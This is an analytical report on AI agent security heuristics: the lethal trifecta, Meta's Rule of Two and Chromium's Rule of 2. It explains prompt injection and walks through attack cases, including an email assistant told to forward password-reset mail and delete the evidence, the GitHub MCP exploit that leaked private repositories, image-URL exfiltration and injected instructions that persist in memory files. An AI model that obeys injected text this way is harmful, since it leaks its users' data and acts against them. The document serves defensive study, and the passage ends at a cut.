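# Do Simple Threat Heuristics for AI Agents Give Real Security or False Assurance?

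## AI agents, prompt injection and what a security rule of thumb is for

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as email, a browser or a database, and act on the results. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and IT work. An agent that can read someone's mail or change their files can also do harm, so whoever builds or approves one has to judge how dangerous it is. Developers and security teams increasingly do this with a threat heuristic, a short rule for judging an agent's risk from a few features of its design. The two best known date from 2025. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on that warning and limited the powers an agent may combine without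 supervision.

Both rules are short enough to remember but leave a great deal out. How agents work and how attackers get control of them determine whether an agent that satisfies one of the rules is safer or only looks safer to its owners.

### One run of an agent

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), Willison gives a working definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces that loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In one example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the text file that describes a software project. The program around the model puts this request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model can produce either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests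 a command that prints the README.

The surrounding program, not the model, executes the command. It appends the README's contents to the old prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. This text is the model's context, from which it generates its next output. The model can then request another call, such as one that edits the file, and the cycle repeats until it produces a closing message. One user request can set off hundreds of calls. Appending the file is the key step for security because whoever wrote the README has now contributed to the text that determines what the agent does next.

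A tool is a function that an agent can call to read or do something. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools from different makers. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema of the inputs it accepts. For example, a weather tool takes a city and returns the temperature as text. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks which to call and when. It recommends but does not require that a person be able to deny a call. A server may also change its list of tools over time, so an agent's powers can change after somebody has reviewed it. The standard has spread widely. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits.

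### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has placed in text the agent reads. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, imagines an email assistant called Marvin. An attacker emails Marvin's owner a message asking Marvin to search the mailbox for "password reset", forward whatever it finds and delete the evidence. The attacker needs only the owner's email address, not a password or access to the owner's computer.

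*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) classes this as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker supplies material that the agent processes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing the prompt. Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison complains that developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

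Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with a still older attack on the telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a similar way. The program sends the command and the user's entry to the database separately, and the database never interprets the entry as a command.

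No one has found the equivalent for language models. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text coded as numbers, and predicts the next token. Nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from data. If a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives both instructions as tokens in the same sequence.

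Developers do label text as coming from the system's developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches models to give some of these labels, or roles, priority over others. This looks like the boundary that David C finds missing. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels count inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. Then they put user messages from 200 real conversations under the label for tool output and ran them through four open models. The way the text sounded outweighed its label, and the classifier attributed the messages to the user with an average probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the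 model. The probability for tool output never exceeded 20%.

The effect also appeared in the models' behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. These were mid-sized models, and larger ones may separate roles more clearly. Training also makes models refuse many known attacks, but recognizing a suspicious request is different from identifying who made it, and an attacker can keep rephrasing the request.

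David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. The designer should assume that an attacker who gets text into the context can use every tool the agent has, and limit the tools accordingly. Threat heuristics are likewise based on what an agent can access and do, because nobody can yet guarantee which instructions it will refuse.

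### What there is to protect

Security specialists traditionally aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. The EchoLeak attack broke it in mid-2025. Chhabra and colleagues describe how emails containing engineered prompts could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

Integrity means that data and actions stay correct. Meta gives the hypothetical example of Email-Bot, an agent that summarizes and answers a person's mail. An injected instruction could make it send phishing messages to that person's friends. This would violate integrity even if no private information left the mailbox, because the agent would have sent deceptive messages in its owner's name.

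Availability means that systems stay usable. If a message induces the same Email-Bot to delete every unread email on the morning of a deadline, the attacker learns nothing and gains no money, but the owner cannot work. An agent can be well defended on one of these aims and vulnerable on another, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the threat.

### Threat modeling and the wish for something shorter

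Threat modeling is the established way to find such weaknesses before an attacker does. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) defines it as systematically identifying threats from an abstract description of a system's design. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether that response is good enough.

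For Email-Bot, even the opening question takes some effort, because someone must list the tools, the accounts behind them, the people who can put text in front of the agent and the places its output goes. They must then ask what can go wrong with each item and with the combinations, since a search tool and a sending tool may be harmless alone but risky together. When the owner connects a calendar, part of the analysis becomes out of date.

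Threat modeling has never been quick. In *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*, Shostack recalls analyzing smartcards with Schneier in 1999, when the method was to "think carefully about the problems" and the people doing it had long experience and time to spare. Few organizations have many such people. Security Compass' *Why Traditional Threat Modeling Fails and How to Get it Right* cites a 2021 industry survey that found about one software security specialist for every 140 developers. That ratio is old, and the company sells threat-modeling software, but its later survey is consistent with a shortage. *The 2025 state of threat modeling and security by design* reports that fewer than half of the companies that do threat modeling do it for every release.

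Agents make the shortage worse because people deploy them without approval. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 54% of organizations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, often without a clear owner. Users also extend the agents they have. A Codex user can add MCP tools in a settings file, and Bolin notes that the sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from MCP servers must supply their own protection. Willison objects that MCP hands security decisions to end users, who would have to understand the danger of each combination of tools before switching it on. A specialist with two weeks cannot review every such decision. The best argument for a one-sentence rule is that users can apply it themselves each time.

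### Real security and false assurance

A short rule gives real security if the systems that follow it suffer less harm than they otherwise would, and false assurance if following it raises people's confidence in a system more than it raises the system's safety. The idea of false assurance is older than AI agents. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance where none is warranted, and they find it both in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work. Sandman (2018), writing on risk communication, points out that every precaution also signals to people that they are safer than before, and so that other precautions may be unnecessary.

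A rule can give real security and false assurance at the same time. Suppose one agent in ten causes a serious incident each year, a rule brings this down to one in twenty, and the team that adopted the rule comes to believe the figure is one in a thousand. The rule has halved the harm, but the team now has a reason to stop keeping logs and to connect the agent to the payroll. If enough teams respond that way, the extra exposure can cancel the gain. Judging a rule therefore takes evidence on both harm and belief. Evidence on harm is hard to get because careful teams are more likely to adopt a rule, and they would probably have had fewer incidents without it.

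Organizations can be confident that they know which AI agents they have and still miss some. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of the agents in their organization, while 82% had discovered previously unknown agents within the past year. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half were highly confident and had also found unknown agents. Some may have been confident because they had just found those agents and cleaned up, so they were not necessarily wrong, but their confidence is still a poor substitute for an inventory.

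How much a rule has to get right depends on its use. A teaching aid only has to make people notice a danger. Willison chose the phrase "lethal trifecta" partly because nobody can guess its meaning. People who heard "prompt injection" had guessed what it meant, often wrongly, and he hoped a more opaque name would make people look up the three things it refers to. A teaching aid can leave out a good deal and still work, provided that people keep thinking after they learn it.

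Developers can use a rule as a design constraint and change the agent to satisfy it. Meta uses its rule this way when it considers limiting Email-Bot to mail from trusted senders or having a person check each draft. The details of such changes matter, because a filter that lets strangers' mail through leaves the danger in place even if the design appears to follow the rule. Meta warns that its rule is not "a finish line".

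When a rule is used as a pass/fail audit test, someone else relies on the verdict. A listing on Socket, a software-security site, describes a scanner that reads a user's MCP configuration, connects to the servers in it and checks for the lethal trifecta among other problems. Such a scanner can examine more configurations than any specialist could. But the person who receives a pass may never see what the test checked, and will easily assume that it covers harms the rule does not mention. A rule that is useful for teaching can therefore be a poor basis for certification. The Threat Modeling Manifesto reflects this concern by ranking finding and fixing design problems above "checkbox compliance".

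Two measures help to compare a short rule with a longer review. Recall is the share of the real threats that a review finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Suppose an agent's design contains 20 real threats, and a reviewer reports 12 findings, of which 9 are real:

- recall = 9 / 20 = 45%
- precision = 9 / 12 = 75%

The reviewer has raised three false alarms and missed eleven of the 20 threats. Anyone who investigates the false alarms will discover them, but the missed threats leave no trace in the review, so a reader who sees nine sound findings out of twelve may think it thorough. Low recall therefore contributes to false assurance more directly than low precision does. It is also harder to measure, because outside an experiment nobody has the full list of threats. Neither precision nor recall measures how serious a threat is, and a review that finds one route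 to the payroll may be more useful than another that finds nine minor problems. A finding also protects no one until somebody changes the agent.

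## What the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two say

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two each consist of three yes-or-no questions about an agent and a way of combining the answers. They differ in what counts as a yes, and an agent can pass one while failing the other, although people often treat them as one rule.

Willison's lethal trifecta has these conditions:

- access to the user's private data
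- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- some means of communicating externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data, and advises users who mix tools to avoid the combination entirely. As a logical test:

- flagged = private data AND untrusted content AND external communication

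Meta's Rule of Two has these:

- [A] the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- [B] it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- [C] it "can change state or communicate externally"

To change state is to alter something that lasts, such as a file, a setting or a database record. An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session, which ends when the agent starts again with a fresh context window. If a request needs all three in one session, the agent may not work autonomously. It needs supervision, either human approval or "another reliable means of validation". So:

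- permitted = NOT ([A] AND [B] AND [C]) OR supervised

Three yes-or-no conditions combine in eight ways. The table applies each rule's own definitions, and Meta's second and third conditions are the wider ones.

| Untrusted input | Private data (Meta: or sensitive systems) | External communication (Meta: or changing state) | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | passes | permitted |
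| yes | no | no | passes | permitted |
| no | yes | no | passes | permitted |
| no | no | yes | passes | permitted |
| yes | yes | no | passes | permitted, [AB] |
| yes | no | yes | passes | permitted, [AC] |
| no | yes | yes | passes | permitted, [BC] |
| yes | yes | yes | flagged | only with supervision |

Under either rule, an agent fails only in the last of the table's eight rows, where all three answers are yes. A single mistaken "no" is therefore enough for a dangerous agent to pass. The table also doesn't record degree. Read access to one person's calendar and full control of the payroll both count as a yes under [B].

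### What Meta changed

Meta's Rule of Two broadens the trifecta's "private data" condition to include sensitive systems, labeled [B], and its "external communication" condition to include changing state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reproduces the diagram from Meta's post, which lists production settings and source code under [B] alongside user data and company secrets. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, later clarified that [B] covers access to any sensitive system.

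A support agent might read tickets from strangers and be able to reset production settings, but be unable to read customer records or send anything out. It passes the trifecta test because it meets only one of the three conditions, exposure to untrusted content. Under the Rule of Two, it has all three properties and needs supervision. Willison welcomed this broader scope, conceding that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration" and that prompt injection can do worse. But he soon objected that an agent with only [A] and [C] can still do harm. Meta's diagram had labelled every two-property combination "safe", and the company changed the label to "lower risk".

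Since Meta's conditions are at least as wide as Willison's, any agent that the trifecta flags also has [A], [B] and [C]. It may still pass Meta's rule, which, unlike Willison's, makes an exception for supervised agents. Willison looks at the tools a user has combined, whereas Meta counts properties per session. Under Meta's rule, one product could therefore browse the web and later edit internal files, provided that it starts a new session in between.

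Starting a new session helps only if no attacker's text carries over into it. One annotator of Meta's post asked whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, which would be crucial for agents that keep a persistent scratchpad. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, describes this problem in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's device. An injected instruction can make OpenClaw modify its memory files, so the malicious behavior survives a restart.

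*ASTELD* attributes the "lethal trifecta" to a Microsoft security analysis and gives the third condition as the ability to "communicate with and act upon external services". That is closer to Meta's [C] than to Willison's original, and *ASTELD* accordingly counts installing software among the dangers. Because the wording varies between sources, two reviewers can both report that an agent avoids the lethal trifecta after checking different things.

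### Email-Bot in three configurations

In Meta's example attack, an attacker sends Email-Bot a spam message with instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker using the Send-New-Email tool. The attack succeeds against an unrestricted Email-Bot because it can read spam [A], search the inbox [B] and send new mail [C]. Meta describes a way to stop the attack at each step.

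In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context. In [AC], it cannot access sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment. It may well follow the spam's instructions, but it has no sensitive data to leak. In [AB], it reads everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, so the attacker never receives the data.

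These designs differ greatly in how useful they are. An assistant that ignores strangers will miss much of most people's mail, and one without a real inbox is useful mainly to its developers. The [AB] design keeps most of the value, and Email-Bot can still send mail under it. Meta leaves out the C because the sending tool is now restricted. "Removing" a condition can therefore mean putting a control on it, in which case the verdict is only as reliable as that control.

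The rule also allows an agent to have all three properties if a person supervises it, such as by checking its drafts. The same Email-Bot could therefore be classified as a two-property agent or as a supervised three-property agent, with identical behavior. Someone who sees only the label [AB] can't tell that the bot's security depends on a person reading drafts.

### A travel assistant, a researcher and a coder

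Meta's other hypothetical agents follow the same pattern. A public travel assistant searches the web [A] and holds the private details it needs for bookings [B]. To restrain [C], Meta would ask a human to confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. It would also limit web requests to addresses returned by trusted sources and bar addresses the agent constructs itself. This second control is necessary because an agent could append a passport number to the address of a page on an attacker's server, and requesting the page would deliver the number. Willison calls such channels "almost limitless", since loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also carry data out.

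A research assistant fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses [C], then reads what comes back [A]. Meta would run the assistant's browser in a sandbox without preloaded session data, so that it is not logged in to the user's accounts. It would also limit the agent's access to private information "beyond the initial prompt" and tell the user how their data might be shared. Because this limit exempts the prompt, a user who pastes in a medical history gives private data to an agent that is nominally [AC].

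The last example is an agent that writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure. It can access some production systems [B] and change them [C]. Its developers want few human interruptions, so Meta proposes controlling its inputs by filtering all data according to who wrote it ("author-lineage"). People would review material that the filter wrongly blocks.

Some teams restrict their agents in similar ways. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports six teams that limit agents to read-only operations, three that keep them in sandboxed or simulated environments, and one that built an abstraction layer between its agents and production. Read-only access removes the part of [C] that involves changing state, but an agent may still leak data through a web request. Of the 27 to 29 deployed systems with answers in the study's survey, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data. These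 systems already have [B], so the property left to give up is [A] or [C].

Meta also allows an agent to move between configurations within a session. In its example, an agent starts in [AC] with access to the internet, then makes a one-way switch to [B] by disabling communication when it turns to internal systems. This agent has had all three properties over the whole session, so the test is whether an attack can complete what Meta calls the full chain from [A] to [B] to [C], rather than how many properties the agent has had.

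The switch has to be one-way because the web pages remain in the context. If the agent regained its connection after reading internal files, an instruction in one of those pages could make it send the files out. The order of the first two steps doesn't matter, since an agent that reads the secrets before the malicious page is equally exposed once it can communicate. Meta's definition of [C] also includes changing state, so the agent must lose its ability to alter internal systems as well as its ability to communicate. Meta leaves such details out "for brevity".

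### What "deterministically reduced" covers

Meta claims that when developers follow the rule, "the severity of security risks is deterministically reduced". This makes sense where ordinary software enforces the restriction. If Email-Bot has no means of sending mail, no wording in a spam message can make it send any. A detector of malicious prompts, by contrast, only makes a successful attack less likely. Willison notes that vendors of such detectors tend to advertise catching 95% of attacks, which is inadequate in web security.

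The actual odds may be even worse. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking, using attacks adapted to each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of them. Willison saw the result as a strong argument that Meta's Rule of Two is the best practical advice available.

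"Deterministically" does not fit all of Meta's examples, however. A fixed list of recipients is deterministic, and so is a browser without logins if its sandbox is secure. Asking a person to confirm a booking is not deterministic, and Meta concedes that a user may blindly click through a warning. The author-lineage filter depends on accurate records of who wrote what. The claim also concerns how much harm an attack can do, not how often it succeeds, since an Email-Bot in a test environment follows instructions in spam as readily as before.

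Meta says that satisfying the rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, the spread of spam or the help an agent might give an attacker. It also says the rule does not address milder results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, not a substitute for them. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires, which the rule does not demand. Meta gives the coding agent access to only some production systems, but with clean inputs it could have access to all of them and still count as [BC].

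A developer who has read these limits has little excuse for false assurance. But the limits take up several sentences near the end of a long post, while the rule fits in one, and people tend to repeat the rule without its limits.

### The ancestor: Chromium's Rule of 2

Meta took the name and part of the idea from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had noted the likeness to the trifecta in August 2025, and dates Chromium's rule to 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to pick no more than two of the following:

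- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

The concern is memory safety. In languages such as C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, which an attacker can exploit with crafted input to take control. Languages such as Rust and Java largely prevent this. Chromium counts an input as untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source or has a complicated format. High privilege is relative, but it includes any process that can do whatever the logged-in user can do.

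Chromium's rule targets memory corruption, a danger its developers had measured. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. Meta's post contains no comparable count for agents.

Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve code that combines all three conditions. The programmer can rewrite it in a safe language or move it into a sandbox, a process stripped of most of its privileges. If the data come from a trusted company, cryptographic proof of their origin is enough. The programmer can also simplify the input before the privileged process handles it. For example, a sandboxed process can decode a PNG image, whose complex format has led to memory bugs, and pass on a plain grid of pixels. Even if a malicious image takes over the decoder, the privileged process receives only a grid that is simple enough to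 check.

The record suggests that this rule changed what people built. According to Chromium's page on memory safety, insisting on the rule prevents developers from shipping features, because a new process for risky data sometimes adds too much overhead. A rule without such drawbacks would probably not change many designs. The overhead also gave Google a reason to look for another way to comply. Google's *Supporting the Use of Rust in the Chromium Project* (2023) presents Rust as a simpler and safer way to satisfy the rule, with less code to write and less security review.

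According to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), a new Rust parser for JSON, a common data format, needed no sandbox and cut the median decoding time by 25 to 40%. By the end of 2025, the released browser no longer contained the old C library for PNG images.

Chrome's font code is a more instructive case because it already complied with the rule. Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw (2025) explain in *Memory safety for web fonts* that Chrome processed fonts in a sandbox "per the rule of two" because the inputs were untrustworthy and the code was unsafe. Security flaws in that code still reached users repeatedly, and one serious flaw took more than ten months to find. The sandbox limited what an attacker could do with such a flaw but did not remove it. The team then replaced the library with one written in Rust. Automated testing of the new code since June 2024 had found 39 bugs by the time they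 wrote, none critical to security. Replacing the unsafe code gave a better result than sandboxing it, but the rule treats both designs as equally acceptable.

Chromium also still doesn't fully comply with the rule after seven years. Chrome's network service, a large C++ component, parses complex data from anyone on the internet, and Chromium places it in the rule's "doom zone". Chrome Security reported sandboxing it on macOS at the end of 2019, but Chromium was still experimenting with a sandbox on Windows in early 2026.

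That July, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) acknowledged that the vast majority of the code was still in C++. Using AI tools to search for flaws, the team had fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. A sandbox flaw found earlier had existed for over 13 years and could have let an attacker read local files. Any component that passed the rule because it was sandboxed had been relying on a flawed boundary.

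### Why Chromium's rule is easier to enforce

Software can check what language a program is written in and what privileges the operating system enforces for its process. Google can report, for example, that 97% of Chrome's own code compiles without triggering strict warnings about unsafe memory buffers. No tool gives a similar figure for how much of what an agent reads is trustworthy.

Applying Chromium's rule still takes judgment. Rust lets programmers exempt sections of code from its safety checks, and Chromium wants experts to review each one. Some Android functions look like Java but run C++ underneath, so they don't count as safe. The project also trusts certain C++ components because of years of testing. A process's privilege rating can also change. In January 2019, Chromium listed the graphics process as having slightly reduced privilege, but the current version lists it as having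 high privilege.

The larger difference is that agents have no equivalent of Rust. LeadDev's *What Your Browser Can Teach You…* (2024), a talk on browser security, points out that C++ is fixed in a browser, so the rule reduces to separating untrustworthy inputs from high privilege. In an agent, the fixed part is the language model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data. By Chromium's logic, an agent that reads untrusted text should therefore not have high privilege. Meta instead divides privilege into what the agent can reach [B] and what it can do [C], and allows either one alongside untrusted text. An [AC] agent in a tight sandbox comes close to Chromium's idea of low privilege, but an [AB] agent that reads strangers' messages and has access to company secrets does not. A pass under Meta's rule can therefore guarantee less than a pass under Chromium's.

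Chromium's security team can also refuse a change before it reaches users, and the project tries to track existing violations so that having the rule isn't mistaken for following it. A person who connects two new tools to an agent at home usually faces no such review. Meta suggests that tool calls could one day declare a Rule of Two configuration, so that software would allow an action, block it or request approval according to the developer's policy. That would automate the last step of the test, but someone would still have to decide which inputs are untrustworthy and which systems are sensitive.

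## Deciding whether an agent meets the conditions

Neither rule comes with a procedure for answering its three questions. Suppose a reviewer is assessing an agent that reads an employee's mail, edits code and shows its answers in a chat window. The reviewer must decide whether an attacker could have written anything the agent reads, whether the agent can reach anything private, and whether data can get out. Each answer depends on how the condition is defined, and the published definitions differ.

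Mail from strangers is untrusted, but mail from a colleague is harder to classify. Meta counts "close friends" as trustworthy senders, so a colleague would presumably count too. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the scoring method for a survey of 100 agents, defines content as untrusted if anyone other than the operator wrote it. By that definition, the colleague's mail is untrusted if the operator is the employee, and arguably trusted if the operator is the company.

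Willison's wording is the safest guide because it covers any route by which an attacker's words could reach the model, whoever the sender is. Colleagues forward customers' complaints, quote long threads and attach suppliers' PDFs, and occasionally someone steals their password. Approving a list of senders therefore doesn't establish who wrote the text in their emails. The author-lineage filter that Meta proposes for its coding agent addresses authorship, but ordinary email has no reliable record of who wrote a pasted paragraph.

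Source code raises a similar problem for the second condition. A company usually keeps its product's code private. Open-source code is public, but the computer it is stored on usually holds private data too. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on mcp.json, a settings file that lists a user's MCP connections and can contain the secret keys to them. An agent that can read any local file can read this one, even if its task only involves public code. The reviewer therefore has to check the agent's permissions as well as its task.

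An agent can meet the third condition without calling any tool. If its answer includes an image, the chat window may automatically fetch it from the address in the answer, and that address can carry stolen data, as in the travel assistant example. Willison therefore counts displaying an image as external communication. It also meets Adversa AI's criterion, which is any default channel that can send bytes outside the operator's trust boundary. Zhao and colleagues looked for tools that send or publish text, so their method would miss this channel. Whether the channel is open also depends on the chat program, which may refuse to load images from unknown addresses, so a list of the agent's tools isn't enough to decide.

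### The GitHub exploit

A demonstration from May 2025 shows how one familiar connection can supply all three conditions. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, keeps each project's files in a repository and offers an MCP server. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner connected this server to the Claude Desktop app, using an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one in which they complained that the project's author was not widely recognized and proposed reading the README files of all the author's repositories. Willison quotes the issue's text in a note also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

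The account's owner then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public game. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

Willison describes this server as mixing all three patterns "in a single tool". It has separate functions for reading issues, reading files and opening pull requests, but the user makes only one connection. A reviewer listing an agent's connections would write "GitHub" once and could easily think of it as a place to keep code. The reviewer would see the danger only by considering the repositories separately, because the public one provides both the untrusted content and a way to send data out, while the private ones provide the private data.

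All the tools were trusted and the server's code had no flaw, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The company, which sells security software for agents, recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that has read a stranger's issue on the public game then cannot open the private projects in the same session. The same connection can therefore meet the conditions in one session and not in another, depending on which repositories the agent uses.

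### Why a verdict expires

Even a correct classification holds only for the tools the reviewer saw. If the employee later adds a tool for posting to a public forum, the agent may then meet its third condition, even though the new tool is harmless alone. MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints about its risks. In March 2026 its developers were considering proposals, some written by GitHub and OpenAI, for further labels on trust and secrecy. But Model Context Protocol (2026) warned against reviewing such labels in isolation, because a tool's risk in a given session depends on how they interact. The maker of a file reader can declare that it reads files, but cannot know whether the user has also connected a mail program.

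An agent can also change without any action by its user. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* lists several ways this happens: an update widens what the agent can search, a new connector extends its reach, or the vendor changes a default setting. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, describe a slower version of this in automated workflows that companies assemble themselves. A team adds a connector one month and an exception the next, each too small to prompt a new review, until nobody understands everything the workflow can do.

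### A census of 12,230 tools

Zhao and colleagues measured how common the ingredients are. They collected 1,360 MCP servers from two hosting sites and one public list, and extracted the descriptions of all 12,230 tools. A language model read each server's tools together and looked for three roles, which correspond to the trifecta's conditions:

- external ingestion: fetching text that an attacker could have written
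- privacy access: reading sensitive local files or a user's personal data
- network access: sending or publishing text to an outside destination

Three reviewers checked the model's answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This process flagged 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky. The team then tested them in Cursor, a programming editor with a built-in agent, and planted fake secrets and text with markers where possible. They confirmed at least one role for 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total.

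| Confirmed roles | Tools |
|---|---|
| External ingestion only | 472 |
| Privacy access only | 391 |
| Network access only | 180 |
| Ingestion and privacy access | 9 |
| Privacy access and network access | 4 |
| Ingestion and network access | 4 |
| All three | 2 |

The other 4,604 suspects may still be harmful. About 30% of the servers required credentials that were hard to obtain, others depended on databases or desktop programs, and some failed to run even when correctly set up.

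A reviewer who judged tools one at a time would find the full trifecta in just two of them. One runs arbitrary commands, so it can download a page, read a file and upload the contents. Judging whole servers hardly helps, since only two of the 1,360 had confirmed tools for all three roles. Yet 128 servers had an ingestion tool, 155 a privacy tool and 96 a network tool, so people can easily assemble the trifecta from separate servers. If someone installed servers from this collection at random, the chance of having all three roles would be roughly:

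- 1 server: 0.1%
- 5 servers: 4%
- 10 servers: 21%
- 20 servers: 60%

These odds are based on the published counts, which leave two servers unaccounted for, too few to change the odds much. Many real users choose servers for mail, files and web search rather than at random, so they probably reach the combination sooner.

The team also tested whether such combinations could be exploited. It built ten chains of three tools each, nine of which used tools from separate servers, and let Cursor run without asking for approval. Private data reached the intended recipient in 36 of 100 attempts, and nine chains worked at least once. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool that creates folders in an online music collection. It met the conditions, since a folder's name can carry text out, but its tools were so unrelated that the injected text never led the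 model to use them in sequence.

The choice of model mattered even more. With one typical chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while attacks usually succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these, and three fixed prompts aren't enough to determine how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Still, an agent would have the same classification under the trifecta with any of the four models, despite the large differences in their resistance.

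The automated sorting of descriptions had an overall precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0%, measured against the reviewers' labels. High recall matters more here, because a single missed condition lets a dangerous agent pass. The model was weakest on privacy access, with a recall of 95.8%, against 99.2% for ingestion and 99.6% for network access. If each condition depends on one tool and the errors are independent, the chance of recognizing all three is:

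- 0.992 × 0.958 × 0.996 ≈ 0.95

So even a sorter this accurate would miss about one in 20 dangerous combinations. The real miss rate may be higher, because the reviewers saw the model's reasoning and answer before giving their own, which made them more likely to agree with it. They spent an average of 21 seconds per tool. Although they worked from the same definitions and descriptions, they classified some tools differently. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

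### Auditing what the code can do

A tool's description can be incomplete or false, so some auditors examine the program itself. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents software that does this in two ways. A static check searches the code and descriptions for patterns such as a call that runs a system command. A dynamic check runs the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs and records which commands, files and network connections it uses.

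They tried both on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static check detected risky capabilities in the two Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, whose language it could not analyze. One of those seven got a risk score of 0.0 even though it had a flaw that let an attacker run arbitrary code. A zero for code the checker couldn't read looks the same as a zero for safe code, so a developer who relies on the score gets false assurance.

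The dynamic check flagged all nine. But the collection contained no safe servers, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. Five JavaScript servers with quite different flaws also all scored 60.7, which suggests that the check may have responded to something they have in common rather than to the flaws. The dynamic check also needs a Linux machine and a lot of manual setup, so hurried developers will be tempted to use only the static check.

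Huang and colleagues also ran their software on 491 samples from a benchmark of tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The software detected 75% of the samples and rated none above medium risk. The researchers suggest that companies could use the static check to block any software build rated critical. No server or sample in their evaluation received that rating, so the check would have blocked none of them.

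Support for more languages would close some of these gaps. But code can only show that a program reads files and opens connections. The user's accounts and settings determine whether those files are private and who can write to the pages the program fetches.

### One hundred agents and 98 flags

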